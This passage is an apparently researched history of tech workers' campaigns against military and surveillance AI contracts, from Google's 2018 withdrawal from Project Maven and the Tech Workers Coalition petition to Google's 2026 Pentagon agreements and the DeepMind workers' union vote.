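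Palantir gained the most. Colonel Cukor had begun working with the company in 2018, while Google was still under contract, so The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) oversimplifies in describing Palantir as filling the gap that Google left. Palantir helped to build the platform on which analysts view Maven's results, a different job from training software to recognize objects. By 2023 the Pentagon was buying Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, without competition. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) drew attention to the notice that justified the purchase. In 2026 The Next Web reported that the Pentagon had made Palantir's Maven a core military system with funding for several years.

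### Google drops the pledge

In February 2025 Google removed its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It also published a report on how it evaluates risk, with methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Google can use such tests to check whether a model works as intended, but they don't settle whether it should sell the model to an army, a question it had answered in its old pledge.

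Google later made two agreements with the Pentagon. On 9 December 2025 it announced that a government version of its Gemini AI would power GenAI.mil, a service for all 3 million of the department's personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) describes the partnership and objects to it. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that critics feared its use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, with few enforceable limits. Google went ahead despite staff protests, and one researcher told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if the company had made the deal "in the dark".

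The phrase "any lawful purpose" reverses Google's 2018 policy. Most weapons are lawful, and Google's pledge mattered because it ruled out work that the law allowed. Google has moved close to the position Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took in October 2018, when he said that in dealing with democracies Microsoft would rely on "our democratic process" and on the ethics of the institutions it worked with.

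Refusing has also become riskier than it was in 2018, when Google risked only the contracts it turned down. Nolan reported that Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have accepted terms similar to Google's. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defense contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic was challenging the label in court as of May 2026.

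| Company | What TWC asked | What it did in 2018 | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | End the Maven contract | Declined to renew Maven but worked on it until March 2019; pledged not to build AI weapons; withdrew from JEDI | Has dropped the pledge; supplies Gemini to the Pentagon, including for classified work |
| Microsoft | Stay out of "the business of war" | Bid for JEDI and publicly defended military work | Has agreed to terms for military AI similar to Google's |
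| Amazon | Stay out of "the business of war" | Bid for JEDI and publicly defended military work | Has agreed to terms for military AI similar to Google's |
| IBM | Stay out of "the business of war" | Bid for JEDI and protested its commercial terms | Won no share of the 2022 cloud contract; not among the companies Nolan listed as accepting terms like Google's |

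## The petition's part in tech worker organizing

### The petition and Google's retreat from Maven

The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) declared victory on 1 June 2018, the day Google said it would let the Maven contract lapse. "We, employees of the tech industry claim this as our victory," it wrote at the top of *Tech should not be in the business of war*. It called Google's decision "just step one" and promised to keep fighting for Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to follow. In that day's newsletter, however, TWC first credited the Google employees who had signed the internal letter, then mentioned its own petition and the researchers' letter.

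Kim, the Google organizer, gave the petition even less importance. Asked about support from outside the company, Kim described the petition in one sentence, then turned to the researchers' letter, which Kim said "had a massive effect". Kim told Tarnoff that the researchers gave the campaign credibility and put "a ton of pressure" on Fei-Fei Li, who was both a Stanford professor and a Google executive. TWC could not apply that kind of pressure with 332 people identified only by first name and last initial.

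Kim could see how colleagues reacted but did not know what executives said to each other. The June announcement was "a huge surprise" to Kim, and some of the organizers had been getting discouraged. Kim's view of what influenced management is therefore an informed guess, though a better one than most outsiders could make.

Kim also described a good deal of pressure from inside Google. Its leaders held three two-hour meetings on Maven, for the American, European and Asian offices, and opened them to every employee. They began with small groups and said they wanted to hear even "unpopular" opinions. Kim took this to mean they hoped some employees would defend the contract, and said none did. One woman who had worked at Google for thirteen years told the executives that, for the first time, she did not trust them. Another tech worker, interviewed by New Socialist, credited the victory to a "patchwork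 of different efforts" but did not list TWC's petition among them. The worker listed the internal petition, the academics' support, the memes, a dozen engineers who quit on the same day, and a few prominent engineers who refused to write the code.

The petition came before Google's retreat, but so did all of these other efforts. In the six weeks between the first recorded signatures and Greene's announcement, the researchers published their letter, employees resigned, and The Intercept published Google's internal emails. Google had also started to give ground before the first recorded signatures, on 11 April, when Greene promised staff a set of ethical principles. No better evidence of the petition's influence has surfaced, such as an executive's email about it or a manager's recollection that it came up when Google was deciding.

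ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* reuses wording from the petition. TWC had warned that "the DoD contracts under consideration by Google, and similar contracts" at other companies "signal a dangerous alliance". Both phrases appear in one sentence of the researchers' letter, which ends with another of TWC's phrases, "one country's military". Eaves quoted that last phrase from the petition when it had 199 signatures, so TWC published it before the researchers' letter appeared in May. The researchers dropped IBM from the list of companies with similar contracts.

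Either the researchers borrowed from TWC or someone worked on both texts. Either way, the petition contributed to the letter that Kim thought so effective. But Kim credited the letter's effect to its signers' standing, which did not depend on TWC's wording. Google would probably have given up Maven even without the petition.

### Meetings, training and Slack

According to Tan and Redwine's 2026 history of the movement, *Against Tech Oligarchy*, TWC had more influence through its ordinary work than through the petition. They call the group a "crucial, if subtle, influence" on organizers at Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft in 2018, and write that many people in the early public campaigns were TWC members, but they give no figures. Both authors are members, and TWC is promoting the book, so they have reasons to rate the group highly.

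Their account of what TWC did is easier to trust because it is specific and other sources confirm parts of it. Chapters held regular meetups that mixed political education with socializing. Many chapters brought in the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, to train people who had never organized. TWC's June 2018 newsletters list a session on legal rights for contractors in Seattle, and the 8 June issue advertises a media training at a Unite Here office in San Francisco.

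Members also studied earlier protests in the industry, including a 1971 boycott that Polaroid workers organized over the company's support for identification systems in apartheid South Africa. They studied Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility as well. Lucy Suchman, who later co-wrote the researchers' letter, helped found that group in 1981.

TWC's Slack workspace connected people who had no other way to meet. It grew from about 500 users in late 2017 to thousands. Some were already organizing at their companies and compared strategies with people elsewhere, while others were looking for a like-minded colleague. Tan, who was organizing at Microsoft at the time, recalls that the company was so large and divided that workers had few internal channels for politics. On TWC's Slack, Tan met other discontented Microsoft employees for the first time and could bring them into an existing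 organizing committee.

This is firsthand evidence that TWC helped people organize inside one of the petition's four targets, but it doesn't show that the petition helped. TWC had told signers it might contact them because of where they worked, and it may have found some of these people that way, but Tan and Redwine describe Slack as the meeting place.

### The letters of June 2018

Within four weeks of Google's announcement, employees at three other companies had written their own letters. They protested immigration enforcement and policing more than war. The Trump administration was separating migrant families at the Mexican border, and tech companies were selling services to the agencies involved.

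Microsoft employees acted first, with a letter on 19 June opposing a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). More than 100 people signed it initially, according to Bach (2018), in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation*. News of a letter at Amazon followed two days later. Employees there wanted the company to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to law enforcement and to remove Palantir from its cloud service, according to Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*. At Salesforce, a business software company, more than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider a contract with Customs and Border Protection.

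The Microsoft letter plainly follows the Google letter. Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its ICE contracts and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy (The Washington Times, 2018), the same words that the Google employees had used. TWC had not used that phrase in its petition. It had called for tech workers to adopt binding ethical standards, whereas the Microsoft employees wanted their employer to write the rules.

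TWC was involved in some of these campaigns in other ways. It wrote in *Issue 5* (2018) that it had "brought attention" to Microsoft's work for ICE two days before the letter appeared. If so, it helped start that campaign by publicizing the contract. In the same issue it renewed the petition's pledge never to "just follow orders", applying it to immigration instead of war. It also helped organize a rally for the Salesforce workers. Of these documented links between TWC and the letters, only the pledge involves the petition, and TWC was repeating its own words.

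The letters became known together as #TechWontBuildIt. TWC used the same name for two open meetings on 2 July, in San Francisco and in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. The public radio station KQED reported that more than 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, including employees of Google and Facebook. Many would speak to reporters only anonymously. One said that his company had threatened to fire him if he talked to the press again, and that he had since hired a lawyer.

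Someone at the back of the room said that if tech workers didn't build a harmful system, no one would. Kim had kept hearing the opposite at Google, where people objected that someone else would build it. The first claim would be true if nearly everyone with the necessary skills refused, but the movement was nowhere near that. KQED's *The Latest Tech 'Disruption'* noted that only a small share of the companies' employees were taking part in the protests.

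None of the three letters led to a retreat like Google's from Maven. Microsoft said it was "dismayed" by the separation of families but kept its ICE contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff called the separations immoral and said Salesforce's software had no part in them. Salesforce also kept its contract. In October, Amazon was still defending its sale of facial recognition to police.

In late July, Microsoft workers and activists from the civil rights group Color of Change delivered more than 300,000 signatures against the ICE contract, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 10* (2018). That was about 900 times as many as TWC's petition had when it closed. But very few of the signers can have worked at Microsoft, and a company has less to fear from strangers than from engineers it would have to replace.

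### The fight over JEDI

TWC had promised in June to press Microsoft, IBM and Amazon over military work, and it made at least one attempt that month. Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 6* (2018) reported that nine of Amazon's competitors, including Microsoft and IBM, were lobbying to divide the JEDI cloud contract. "If you work at one of these companies," TWC wrote, "find one or two concerned friends and start raising the noise." This was a better way to start a campaign than another public petition, since it asked people to begin with colleagues they trusted. But the item came near the end of an issue mostly about immigration.

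When Google withdrew from JEDI on 8 October, TWC again claimed a win for workers. TWC wrote on Twitter that Google had spent heavily on courting military officials and "only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure" (CircleID's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon’s $10B Cloud Competition* (2018)). TWC also told Bloomberg that workers "have significant power, and are increasingly willing to use it" (repeated in Gizmodo's *Google Drops Bid for Massive Military Cloud Computing Contract Amid Employee Pressure*).

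Google had sought the Pentagon's business, which shows that it wanted the contract but not why it gave up. It lacked some of the security certifications it needed, but that may not have been the only reason. AI Business (2018) found it unclear how much the missing certifications had mattered. Employees may have had some influence, since Google also cited its AI Principles, which it had written during the Maven protests.

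Microsoft employees published their own letter against JEDI on 12 October. It demanded that Microsoft stay out, as TWC had in April, but that resemblance is weak evidence of a link. The writers said they were following the example of "those who took action at Google, Salesforce, and Amazon", according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An open letter to Microsoft*. Tan's story makes it plausible that some of them had met through TWC, but it does not establish who wrote the letter.

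The letter had little chance of success. The writers told Microsoft in the headline not to bid, but the letter appeared a few hours after the deadline for bids. They did not say how many employees supported it, and a spokesperson said Microsoft could not verify that it was authentic, Gizmodo reported.

The Microsoft employees were also asking for more than the Google employees had. Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades, and its products were on American bases, ships and aircraft. Google could leave Maven by declining to renew one small contract, but Microsoft would have had to close an established line of business to get out of "the business of war."

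### Why victories became rarer

Tarnoff argues in his history of the movement that the Maven campaign mattered most as an example to other tech workers. After Trump's election, many of them wanted to act but did not know how. The Google employees pressured management collectively, as TWC had been urging, and won. People at other companies then tried the same thing.

He attributes its success to the labor market. Software engineers were expensive to hire and could easily find other jobs, so management feared bad morale. Employees could threaten profits without going on strike, just by showing organized discontent. Some Stanford students made a similar threat, pledging not to interview at Google until it adopted a firm policy against military work. They told The Nation that AI depended on highly trained people who were in short supply.

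Tarnoff's claim that the protest spread is supported by the dates and by the Microsoft employees who cited Google's workers by name. He is less convincing where he implies that the Google campaign put TWC's model into practice, because Google's employees had also learned about organizing from others. After a 2017 harassment campaign against some staff, Google employee Liz Fong-Jones had brought in a labor group to explain employees' legal right to act together. Kim described TWC as an outside group that Google workers should build ties with.

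Kim had predicted that a refusal at one company would empower workers at others to refuse. Workers at other companies did protest, but their employers did not follow Google.

Abdalla (2025) writes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that such wins have become "increasingly infrequent", partly because companies have adapted. They punish protesters more often, and some now sign contracts with clauses that bar them from cancelling because of worker pressure. Such a clause would have prevented Google from breaking the Maven contract, as TWC demanded, but not from letting it expire, as Google did.

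Abdalla searched American newspapers for protests and other actions by Google and Microsoft workers and found 153, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla acknowledges that the count covers only two companies and that editors may have lost interest in the subject. The count also doesn't measure how many actions succeeded, so the claim about success rests more on well-known cases than on measurement. Those cases do support the claim, and Maven was an unusually easy contract to give up.

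Abdalla also writes that petitions by workers have historically been more effective than those by outsiders. Abdalla gives no data for this, but the claim fits both the 300,000 signatures at Microsoft and TWC's petition, which anyone could sign.

Employees now risk more by protesting. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organizers at 28 American workplaces, recruiting some through TWC's Slack. They describe firings and mass layoffs as increasingly common forms of retaliation, and note that companies adopting AI have been laying off engineers as well as support staff. Engineers who doubt they could find another job are in a weaker position than the engineers Tarnoff described. At Microsoft, an organizer named Nasr held a vigil on campus in October 2024 for people killed in Gaza. He says the company fired him by phone the next day, according to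 In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

### Worker campaigns in 2026

Military AI became a labor issue again in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that kill without human oversight. On 27 February, groups of workers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued their first joint statement, published in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). They called on their own executives to refuse similar terms and to disclose any contracts with immigration agencies. A union group from Google DeepMind in the UK signed the statement, but TWC did not.

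TWC signed a second statement on 30 March with the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union and three other groups. Congress was about to vote on renewing a surveillance law. The signers wanted Congress to stop government agencies from buying personal data without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

These demands are narrower than the petition's. Under the March proposals, Google could sell the Pentagon a lot of AI, including software like Maven's, as long as a person made the decision to kill. The signers still held the larger aim, since they also wrote that they would not stand for the use of their labor "for war", but they had moved to a demand that a legislature could write down and enforce.

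A law would also apply to every company, so none could take up work that another had refused. But tech workers have much less power over Congress than over their employers, because Congress does not need to recruit them.

In 2018 TWC collected signatures from individuals and hid where they worked. In 2026 the signers were organizations, including several unions, so members could take a position without signing their own names. This protects members, but outsiders can't tell how many of them agree. Not every union has the power to bargain, either. The Alphabet Workers Union, for example, is a minority union, so it represents workers who choose to join but cannot negotiate a contract for the whole workforce.

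As in 2018, Google employees signed a letter, this time against classified military work, but Google made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. This is the closest available comparison with the Maven campaign because the company and the tactic were the same, though the result was the opposite. It suggests that a letter alone is no longer enough to stop such an agreement. It doesn't prove that employees have lost their leverage, because Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026, after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for doing so.

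Some DeepMind workers seem to have drawn that conclusion. Nolan reported that staff in the UK voted to unionize over military AI contracts. In 2018, Kim said that a union was "never on the table" in the Maven campaign, though some Google employees were beginning to discuss one. A union contract could provide the enforcement that TWC's "binding ethical standards" lacked. Google would first have to recognize the DeepMind workers' union, and then bargain over which customers it serves, which companies usually decide alone. The DeepMind workers may be better placed than most to try, because researchers who can build frontier AI are still hard to replace.
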